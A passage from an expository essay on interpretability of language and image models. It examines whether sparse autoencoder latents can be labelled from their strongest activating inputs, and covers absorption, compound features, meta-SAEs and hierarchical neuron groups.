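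Many features also have little effect on their own, as the low faithfulness scores of transcoder latents suggest. *Circuit Insights* proposes testing groups of latents or whole circuits instead. It would be odd to call a latent meaningless just because others can produce the same effect, so a better version of the view counts a feature's contribution on the inputs where it normally fires. This leaves open how to divide an effect that several features produce together.

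Edge detectors and other early features affect the output only through many later ones. Landau and Keren draw on Shea's idea that a state's content depends partly on its *consumers*, the parts of the system that use it. On this account, an edge detector means "edge" because curve detectors use it as a sign of edges. But that explanation relies on the meaning of the curve detectors, which depends on their own consumers. Labelling therefore has to start at the output and work backwards, and an error in a later label affects every earlier one.

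An image classifier outputs classes that people chose, such as "black widow", but a language model outputs tokens, which leaves open whether a feature that promotes "war" represents wars or just the word. Chalmers calls this question tricky. He thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. However, the list of tokens a feature promotes would look the same whether it represented wars or the word.

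## Do the strongest activating inputs represent the rest?

Most feature labels are based, directly or indirectly, on the inputs that activate some feature most strongly. All these labels depend on the assumption that whatever causes a feature's strongest activations also causes its weaker ones.

A feature's strongest activating inputs may not represent the rest. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 inputs in a dataset. Cause A makes it fire at strength 9 on 40 of them, and cause B makes it fire at strength 3 on the other 960. A researcher who looks at the 20 strongest inputs sees only A and labels the feature "A". But A accounts for only 4% of the firings. It contributes 40 × 9 = 360 to the total activation, while B contributes 960 × 3 = 2,880, so A's share of the total is only about 11%.

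As with the any-part car detector, the label may still be good enough if weak activations have little effect on the rest of the network. But if the next unit responds in proportion to the feature's activation, B has eight times as much total influence as A, so the label describes only the smaller part of the feature's effect.

A label can also be too broad. The 20 strongest activating inputs may all concern A even though the feature activates on only some inputs that concern A. Looking at more activating inputs won't reveal this, because they don't include the inputs about A that fail to activate the feature.

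### Early warnings

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units of image networks, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. So similarity among a feature's strongest inputs doesn't show that the network uses that feature. Superposition may explain this result. A random direction overlaps a little with many features, and its strongest inputs may be those on which the best-aligned features are very active.

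The strongest inputs can also suggest a different meaning in each dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, reports this for BERT, an early transformer language model. For example, one interpretation of neuron 221 involved song titles, but among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, those that activated it most strongly had nothing to do with the meanings of song titles. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

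The most extreme sentences along a given direction can have a different theme in each dataset. One cause is that BERT places different datasets in different regions of its activation space, so these sentences can come from a different cluster in each dataset. The separation is clear enough that a simple classifier can identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Another cause is that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Some directions track a concept everywhere, while others do so only within one dataset or one small region. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a single dataset, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several.

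Both results are about neurons and random directions, not SAE latents. These early warnings would matter less if each SAE latent had the same meaning at every activation strength.

### Strong and weak activations of the same feature

A neuron's strongest activating inputs clearly don't represent the rest. When Mu and Andreas inspected units of an image network at their highest activations, they judged that 31% fired for unrelated concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* repeated the inspection on 128 randomly chosen units, included weaker activations, and found that about 85% fired for unrelated concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because a wider range gives more chances to find an unrelated concept. Some of the weaker ranges also had labels so unspecific that the unit probably wasn't responding to any particular concept.

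But weak activations can sometimes have a specific meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) recorded the activations of neurons in a Llama model on news articles about different topics. For the neurons most relevant to a topic, the activations for each topic roughly formed a bell curve around their own average, with limited overlap between topics. A medium activation of such a neuron can therefore indicate a different topic from a strong one. The strongest inputs would reveal only the topic at the top of the range.

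*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes two SAE latents from a version of BERT that sorts news articles by topic. The first latent's strongest activations are all on words about nuclear weapons, such as "bombs" in a phrase about building atomic bombs. Its weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, concern international conflict more broadly, including troops sent to Afghanistan and a threat from Pakistan. The second latent's strongest activations are on the Space Shuttle. At weaker activations, between 1.94 and 2.82, it also fires on space probes, Star Trek fans, and the verb "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space.

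The nuclear latent probably needs only a broader label, such as "armed conflict, especially nuclear weapons". Its activation on the verb "shuttled" looks more like a mistake, or a sign that the latent responds partly to spelling. Kerrigan and colleagues say that the strongest activations commonly have a clear focus while weaker ones are noisier, but they don't report how common this is. Their type of SAE also activates exactly eight latents on every token, so a latent may sometimes fire weakly just because no other latent fits better.

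Other SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined about 80,000 firings of such latents in layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. The median firing was at 1.67 times the latent's threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of it. Most firings in that layer were therefore not borderline, which makes it harder to dismiss all but the strongest as noise. But firings well above the threshold can still differ in meaning from the strongest ones. If the feature with causes A and B had a threshold of 1.8, all 960 B firings would also be at 1.67 times the threshold.

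### Latents that stay silent on similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for labels that are too broad. For each latent, they collected 15 short extracts that activate it. Ten were the strongest they could find, and they drew the other five at random, favouring stronger activations. They then asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts similar to these extracts. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. The test doesn't use written labels, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

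The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was 0.24, so a good label score is only weak evidence that a latent will fire on similar text.

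The share of insensitive latents might be higher without the researchers' filter, which kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, and latents that often failed to fire on their own examples after these were shortened. They acknowledge that this may favour simple latents. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, for all seven SAE types they tested. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one.

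A low score could also mean that the language model had written the wrong kind of texts. To check this, annotators compared individual texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The latent may still have responded to a difference that the annotators overlooked, but people writing a label from the same examples would probably overlook it too.

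High sensitivity doesn't show that a label covers all of a latent's firings. The new texts mostly resemble the strongest examples, so a latent could fire on all of them even if most of its firings had another cause.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt examined latents from SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", including in the word "coffin". They confirmed this by suppressing the latent while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote "coffin", but with the latent suppressed it used other words, such as "casket". The latent seems to affect whether the model writes words beginning with "coff" rather than whether it represents the concept of coffee.

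Other labels failed in similar ways. A latent labelled as being about Morocco fired on "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on exposure in photography.

These mistakes can happen even if weak and strong activations have the same cause. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on every word that begins with "coff", and 98% of those words in the dataset are "coffee". The chance that 20 examples all show "coffee" is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 200 examples, it falls to about 2%. The examples are representative of the dataset, but other words, such as "coffin", are too rare in it for a small sample to reveal what the latent responds to.

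Ronge and colleagues chose their cases to caution against hasty generalisation and don't claim the cases are representative. They also found latents that matched their labels. A coffee latent in layer 18 fired more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee, and it also worked on German and Japanese text. When they suppressed it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

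### Strongest inputs that have no content

Some latents activate most strongly on the special token that marks the beginning of every text. Ronge and colleagues list one in layer 20 with the label "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". Its activation is 100.5 on that token and lower everywhere else, so a label based only on the strongest input would be "start of text". But amplifying this latent pushed the model's output towards the topic in its label, although the model also became somewhat more erratic. The weaker inputs are therefore a better guide to this latent's meaning than the strongest one.

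A plausible cause is *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that transformers produce at particular tokens, often the first one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan found that 70–99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. An SAE has to reconstruct this dominant signal, and it can do so in many ways.

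Suppose the signal is the vector (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can reproduce it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it, each with an activation of about 8.3, because their second entries cancel. Removing either latent from this pair leaves a large error, so both appear important to the model. But another training run may find a different pair that works just as well.

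Delisle and Tan observed this pattern in several models. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They then removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of important latents with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing the size of the activations also largely solved the problem, because a single latent with an activation of 10 incurs a smaller penalty than two latents with activations of 8.3 each.

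Only about 1% of latents rebuild the dominant direction in this way, so massive activations can't explain most bad labels. But researchers often choose which latents to study by importance, and these latents dominate the top of that ranking. In the Llama models, these latents fire almost only at the start of a text, so their strongest inputs reflect a token's position rather than its meaning.

### Suppression that the activation hides

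Very different inputs can give a feature the same activation, because the activation is computed from a total. In the any-part car detector, a bicycle on the roof cancels the contribution of the three car parts, so the total is −0.5, the same as for a blank wall. The ReLU turns both totals into 0, so the car and the wall rank equally when inputs are sorted by activation.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking at images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. It illustrates why with a banana detector, which needs some way of not firing on duck bills because they are also yellow and curved. A label should ideally mention this inhibition, but the strongest activating inputs won't show duck bills because the detector doesn't fire on them.

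Features can also be studied through the images that push them furthest below zero, but these images need not be meaningful, because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. In an experiment, people learned to predict these images from a feature's strongest activating images in the first layer of an image network, but not in later layers.

To find tense images, Hamblin and colleagues calculate each earlier unit's contribution to the feature f on one image, as its activation hᵢ times the slope ∂f/∂hᵢ. They then add up the positive and negative contributions separately:

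E⁺ = Σᵢ max(hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ, 0)

E⁻ = Σᵢ max(−hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ, 0)

Here f is the feature's value before the ReLU. The wall has E⁺ = 0 and E⁻ = 0, while the car with the bicycle has E⁺ = 3 and E⁻ = 3. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ should be close to f, apart from constants such as the bias. The researchers found that this difference correlated almost perfectly with the values of output units in several image networks when they measured contributions from most hidden layers, but poorly when they measured from the pixels.

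They applied the method to one of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Plain patches of colour produced almost no excitation or inhibition. Some tense images had a curve that excited the detector in one place and a curve that inhibited it in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place. These were harder to interpret, so they synthesised one picture that exaggerates whatever excites the detector and another that exaggerates whatever inhibits it. They used images on which the detector was just below zero and would have fired without its negative weights.

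Superposition can give an image high values of both E⁺ and E⁻ even when the image contains nothing relevant to the detector. Unrelated features that overlap slightly with the detector's inputs excite it by accident, and the network may use negative weights to cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues tested for such cases in a toy network that computes absolute values. High values of both are therefore a reason to look for an exception to the label, such as "cars, unless there is a bicycle", but not proof of one.

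### Better samples of inputs

Many of these problems have a simple remedy, which is to show the label writer better examples. But a broader sample isn't automatically a better one. For the feature with causes A and B, the share of examples that show A varies greatly with the sampling method:

| Examples | Share that show A |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| Ten strongest and five weighted by activation, as in Tian and colleagues | about 70% |
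| 100 drawn by the CircuitLens method in *Circuit Insights* | about 30% |
| 20 drawn at random | 4% |
| Five from each quarter of the ranking, as in Kim and colleagues | 4% |

Sampling from each quarter does no better than random sampling here, because A makes up only 40 of the 250 inputs in the top quarter. There is about a 41% chance that none of the 20 examples shows A. In that case, the writer would label the feature "B", which fits most of the firings but not the strongest ones.

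The CircuitLens method is more likely to include both A and B. It divides a latent's activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each input a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of inputs in its bin, so an input in a crowded bin is less likely to be selected. If A and B fall into different bins, each A input has a weight of about 0.036 and each B input about 0.002. The first input drawn then has about a 42% chance of being from A. Over 100 draws, A's share falls to about 30%, because the method samples without replacement and the 40 A inputs begin to run out.

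Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that sampling from the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a latent's general behaviour, but their results don't establish this. The labels that best predicted what activates a latent were based only on strong examples from a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, while the samples from the whole range came from just 24 million tokens. Encouragingly, labels based on the smaller dataset were still competitive with other methods and sometimes better. A fair test would draw both kinds of sample from the same dataset.

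A sample of activating inputs can't include the car with the bicycle or the texts on which a latent unexpectedly doesn't fire. For these, whoever writes the label needs near-misses. Ronge and colleagues give the example of a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, but it fires after "cup of" and in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison". These three or four small changes to the text show that the latent responds to a phrase about drinking and doesn't depend on coffee.

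### Grouping inputs by cause

A writer who sees inputs with several causes mixed together may produce a vague label such as "words on a variety of topics". CircuitLens therefore sorts the inputs before anyone labels them. It could sort them by topic, but two texts on different topics may activate a latent for the same reason. It sorts them by what made the latent fire instead:

1. For each input, it lists the earlier latents and the attention heads that contributed most to the activation. For attention heads, it also records how far back in the text the information came from.
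2. It drops any contributor that appears in too few of the inputs.
3. It compares every pair of inputs by the intersection over union of their lists of contributors, also called the *Jaccard similarity*.
4. It groups similar inputs with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance and can leave out inputs that fit nowhere.

A language model then describes each group separately and combines the descriptions into one label.

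For the any-part car detector, a lone wheel and a lone window have no contributors in common, so their similarity is 0. They could form separate groups even though both activate the detector at 0.5. A complete car has a similarity of 1/3 with either part, and a picture with both a wheel and a window has a similarity of 1/2 with either. The number of groups depends partly on how strict the grouping is, because a lenient setting could link this last picture and the two lone parts into one group, while a strict setting would keep all three apart.

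With the settings that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used, the average number of groups per latent in Gemma-2-2B varied by layer:

| Layer | Groups per latent | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | Latents mostly respond to single tokens |
| 7 | 4.5 | Few latents have only one group |
| 12 | 2.8 | Many latents have one group, and others have a great many |
| 21 | 2.95 | Fewer extreme cases than in layer 12 |

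Outside the first layer, the average latent fires for several different reasons, so it is risky to assume that 20 strong examples cover them all. But the counts don't show how strongly each group of inputs activates the latent. If every group includes some of the latent's strongest activations, the top examples may represent them all.

A latent whose activating inputs fall into several groups may still have a single meaning. Latent 619 in layer 12 has multiple groups, and the words within each group have something in common but no clear pattern. The researchers found the pattern by looking at the earlier tokens that contributed through attention. Each activating word refers to something that the text has already mentioned or marks with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". A reasonable label would be "a reference to something already identified". Someone who looked only at the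 activating words would probably list their topics and miss this pattern.

The researchers' inspection suggests that the method finds both main causes and minor variations on them, and better settings might merge some of the groups. Layer 12 also has the most latents whose inputs don't fit any group, so the method can't explain why those latents fire.

### Faults of the label and faults of the feature

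Better examples can help only if the feature has a meaning that a label can describe. The feature with causes A and B could be accurately labeled "A or B". If B were a jumble of unrelated inputs, no label would be accurate, and the problem would be with the SAE.

Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers independently use DECODE to diagnose all 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could see the labels and scores, along with 20 examples for each latent from across its range of activations. They began with pairs of similar latents. One latent fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different latent. Each label looked accurate by itself, and a researcher could see that the division was arbitrary only by comparing the two.

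The overall results were similar for all three:

| Diagnosis | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| The label fits | 45–51% |
| The examples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| The label misses a pattern in spelling or context | 5–9% |
| Two latents divide a concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

If these figures are right, the SAE causes most failures and writing better labels would fix only a few, but the figures are not very reliable. The researchers gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 85–106 latents each, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. One of the tool's developers later diagnosed 233 of the latents more slowly, with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with these slower diagnoses was 0.60–0.65 for the hand diagnoses and only 0.23–0.29 for the classifier's.

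The hand diagnoses support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The researchers found no coherent pattern in 18–24% of the latents they diagnosed by hand, and in another 6–11% they found a pattern that the label missed. These latents weren't a random sample, because the tool selects the ones most useful for training the classifier.

The "no coherent pattern" category may also include latents that would look clear from their strongest inputs alone. The examples came from all activation strengths, so a researcher might put the Space Shuttle latent in this category because of "shuttled" and Star Trek. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings may need their own category. They also tested replacing human judgement with simple cut-offs on the label scores and on the similarity between latents. Of the latents that the reference set classed as incoherent, 58% passed these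 cut-offs. A good score therefore doesn't rule out that a latent is a mixture.

### What would settle the question

None of these studies reports the most useful missing figure, which is how much of a latent's effect on the model comes from firings with the same cause as its strongest ones. Researchers could estimate it for a random sample of latents, including rare and poorly labeled ones. They would need inputs from the whole range of activations and from several datasets, because the strongest inputs for a BERT neuron suggested different meanings in different datasets. They could then group the firings by cause, as CircuitLens does, and measure how much of the effect comes from the groups that contain the 20 strongest.

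For the feature with causes A and B, A could account for anywhere from 11% of the effect, if the next unit responds in proportion to the feature's activation, to 100%, if that unit ignores weak activations. To find out, the researchers could suppress the feature on only the B inputs, then on only the A inputs, and compare how much worse the model predicts text in each case.

If the groups with the strongest inputs accounted for, say, 90% of the effect in most latents, labelling by the strongest inputs would be a sound shortcut, and researchers could treat most other firings as noise. If the figure were closer to 11%, most labels would describe a small part of what their latents do, even if the labels scored well. For the shortcut to be sound, latents would also have to fire on nearly all new texts that fit their labels. Near-misses would show whether the exceptions follow a rule that the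 label could include, such as the one about bicycles.

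## Which parts is a compound feature made of?

A compound feature can inherit its meaning from its parts only if it has a definite list of parts. The car detector has one because we chose its three inputs. In a language model, the list comes from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, and a researcher chooses how many latents to use. A small dictionary might have one latent for wheels, while a larger one has separate latents for car wheels, bicycle wheels and truck wheels. A car detector that reads from the small dictionary inherits the label "wheel", but one that reads from the larger dictionary inherits "car wheel", which already contains the label of the whole. Both dictionaries may describe the activations well, and if neither is the right one, there is no right label to inherit.

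### Why sparsity favours compounds

The sparsity penalty favours one latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Both can rebuild the activations perfectly, and the nine latents add no information, but sparse training favours them even if colour and shape are independent in the data.

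But compounds take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents as separate features and 100 as pairs. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A small dictionary has no room for this many latents, so we should expect more compounds as dictionaries grow. Some newer SAEs limit how many latents can be active instead of using a penalty. The incentive to learn compounds is the same, because using one latent for "red triangle" leaves room for another latent to describe something else.

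A "red triangle" direction overlaps with the directions for other red things, but directions can also overlap when their features share no part. Olah's *Distributed Representations* distinguishes two ways a network can spread a representation over many neurons. In *composition*, the network describes an item with several independent features, such as its colour and its shape. In *superposition*, directions overlap only because the network lacks room to separate them, and the features may be unrelated.

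The size of an overlap gives some indication of whether it comes from a shared part or from chance. If the directions for "red", "square" and "circle" are at right angles to each other and equally strong, "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share one of their two parts. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore good evidence of a shared part, while 0.05 is not. Many of the similarities researchers measure lie between these values.

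### A dictionary of decoder vectors

If latents are compounds, it may be possible to take them apart with the same tool that produced them. Leask and colleagues do this with a *meta-SAE*, a second sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder vectors of the first:

1. They trained an ordinary SAE with 49,152 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.
2. They took its 49,152 decoder vectors as a new dataset, ignoring when each latent fires.
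3. They trained a meta-SAE on these vectors with only 2,304 latents, called *meta-latents*, of which about four could be active for each vector.
4. They read each original latent as a mixture of its active meta-latents.

In symbols, the decoder vector of latent i is approximately

dᵢ ≈ Σₖ mᵢₖuₖ + c

where uₖ is the direction of meta-latent k, mᵢₖ is its strength in latent i, and c is a constant vector. Because the second dictionary is so small, each meta-latent has to serve about 85 latents on average, and it can do that only if it captures something they have in common.

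To label the meta-latents, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini label the original latents from texts that activate them. They then showed it all the latents that use a given meta-latent and asked what those latents share. The results include these decompositions:

| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
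| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

These lists mix properties, associations and spelling. Einstein was a scientist, but Californian cities are only associated with Android, and the capital E is part of how Einstein's name is spelled. The lists also don't define the compounds, since "scientist", "famous", "German" and "capital E" also fit the Nobel-winning chemist Manfred Eigen. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so some of what distinguishes one compound from another may lie in the remaining 45%.

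In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a latent's meta-latents and chose the latent's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the decompositions clearly carry information about the latents. But the four wrong labels came from random latents, so one informative meta-latent label would often be enough to pick out the right one. Choosing between similar labels, such as Einstein, Newton and Bohr, would be a harder test of whether the meta-latents determine which latent they make up.

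A decoder vector also doesn't specify how a feature's parts combine. The two car detectors could have the same decoder vector, so even a perfect decomposition of it wouldn't determine whether to join the items with "and" or "or".

### The parts change with the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues also compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Their method, *stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked something that the new latent supplies. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented the same thing already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The researchers can correct this by removing the smaller SAE's latents that overlap with the new one.

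Trying every combination would take too long, so a rule of thumb is used to identify new latents. A latent counts as new if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE are new compared with the SAE that has 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error also rises, but only from 2.23 to 2.52.

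The other latents resemble ones that the smaller SAE already has. Some are narrower versions of a single earlier latent, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In an earlier study, for example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. But some latents in the larger SAE resemble several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Composition explains these cases, which splitting alone doesn't.

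The meta-latents support this explanation because they closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, although the meta-SAE was not trained on the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore close to mixtures of latents in a small one.

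For inheritance, this means that a small dictionary omits some of the parts, while a large one has already fused some of them. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic* (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). They conclude that no single size of SAE provides such a set, though they don't rule out that one exists. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small models, and the threshold for counting a latent as new is a matter of judgement (they used 0.4 for Gemma). But reconstruction was still improving at the largest size they tried, so they found no sign of a size at which the list would be complete.

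### Training against decomposable latents

If sparsity causes the fusion, one remedy is to penalise it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the SAE and the meta-SAE together. For each latent, the main SAE pays a penalty

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder vector dᵢ, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. With σ² = 1, a vector that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly has a penalty of 1. A squared error of 0.5 reduces it to 0.61, and a squared error of 1 to 0.37. The average penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, is added to the usual loss. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which keeps looking for new shared directions as the main SAE moves away from the old ones.

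The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. At the best setting, the average strength of the correlation between pairs of latents' activations fell by 7.5%. Labels also scored slightly higher on a version of the fuzzing test, in which a judge has to tell a real activating example from an altered one. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of the matched latents improved. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

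These gains are small and don't continue as the penalty becomes stronger, which contradicts Levinson's claim that the effect grows steadily with λ. With λ at 0.3, the correlations fell by 1.5% to 7.5%, depending on σ². With λ at 1, they rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and the reconstruction became much worse. Levinson's plausible explanation is that a strong penalty separates directions even when they overlap for a good reason. This limits the method, because a decoder vector that is hard to rebuild from shared parts may belong to either an atomic feature or a compound that training has distorted.

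The examples are encouraging, but they separate the senses of a word rather than the parts of a compound. The ordinary SAE has one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE has one for "too hot" and another for "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" separates into latents for baking and for web browsers. The original latent fires on either sense of "cookies", whereas a red triangle is both red and a triangle, and Einstein's meta-latents are likewise supposed to apply together. Levinson grants that a latent for Einstein may still be a good use of a place in the dictionary.

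The new latents aren't always easier to label. The original "too" latent had a fuzzing score of 0.727, while its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

### The word "short"

Einstein's capital E may be a sign of *absorption*, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered the effect in *A is for Absorption* by studying spelling, where the right answers are not in dispute.

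Latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can give that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead. A linear probe trained to detect words that start with S was used to test whether latent 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085's activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the model.

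They then tested which part of latent 1085 the model used for spelling. The prompt gave examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T, and asked for the first letter of "short". Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the other letters, far more than removing any other latent did. Once they had taken the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the small "starts with S" component.

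A simplified calculation shows why training produces this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose s and t are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation vector for "short" is s + t.

| Solution | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "short" latent on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
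| Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second solution, the specific latent has the decoder vector (s + t)/√2, so it can reconstruct "short" by itself. The general latent keeps s as its decoder vector, but its encoder vector becomes s − t. On "short" this gives (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the general latent doesn't activate. On other words that start with S, it still gives 1. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty.

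Combining "red" and "triangle" into one feature improves sparsity by the same amount, but those two features can occur separately. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature never occurs without the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one without affecting the other two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

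The three ways of labelling give different results here. The strongest inputs of latent 1085 all contain the word "short", so a label based on them mentions only that word. The latent's decoder vector and its effect on the model both reflect the word and the word's first letter. The strongest inputs of latent 6510 suggest the label "words that start with S", which correctly describes what the latent writes but not when it fires.

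Inheritance can reveal the missing connection, but it is hard to recognise. Suppose a later latent has s as its encoder vector. In the simplified example, its virtual weight is 1 from the general latent and 0.71 from the "short" latent. On the word "short", the "short" latent has an activation of 1.41, so the later latent still receives a total of 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. A researcher who combined the labels would get "starts with S, or the word 'short'", and would have to notice that "short" itself starts with S. In Gemma the absorbed component is much smaller, so a method that keeps only unusually large weights could miss it.

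Some kinds of splitting don't cause this problem. Chanin and colleagues also found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l, and a researcher can use the two together to detect the letter. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered over any number of specific latents, and a researcher can't find them from the general latent's activating examples.

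### A hierarchy of neuron groups

Chanin's spelling task supplies its own hierarchy. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for hierarchies in the model's neurons without training a sparse autoencoder. They recorded the activations of a feed-forward layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

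A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons. The method keeps only the strongest 1% of the weights in each column (5% in GPT-2). Y records how strongly each group contributes to each token. Its entries can't be negative, so a group can be present or absent on a token but can't be subtracted.

Factorising Z again into fewer groups, and repeating the step, produced more general features. On sentences about units of time, the first features in GPT-2 Small included ones for individual days. Later steps merged these into features for the weekend, the middle of the week, and finally days of the week in general. The features for the seven days share a core set of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own.

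In an experiment on GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared core of neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit and lowered nearly all the others. For Tuesday, the increase was only 0.5, while the logits of the other six days fell by 2.2 to 3.3. "Tuesday" therefore seems to consist of a general part and a specific part, but the specific part works mostly by ruling out the other days. Its best label might be "none of the other days", which researchers would probably not expect as a component of Tuesday.

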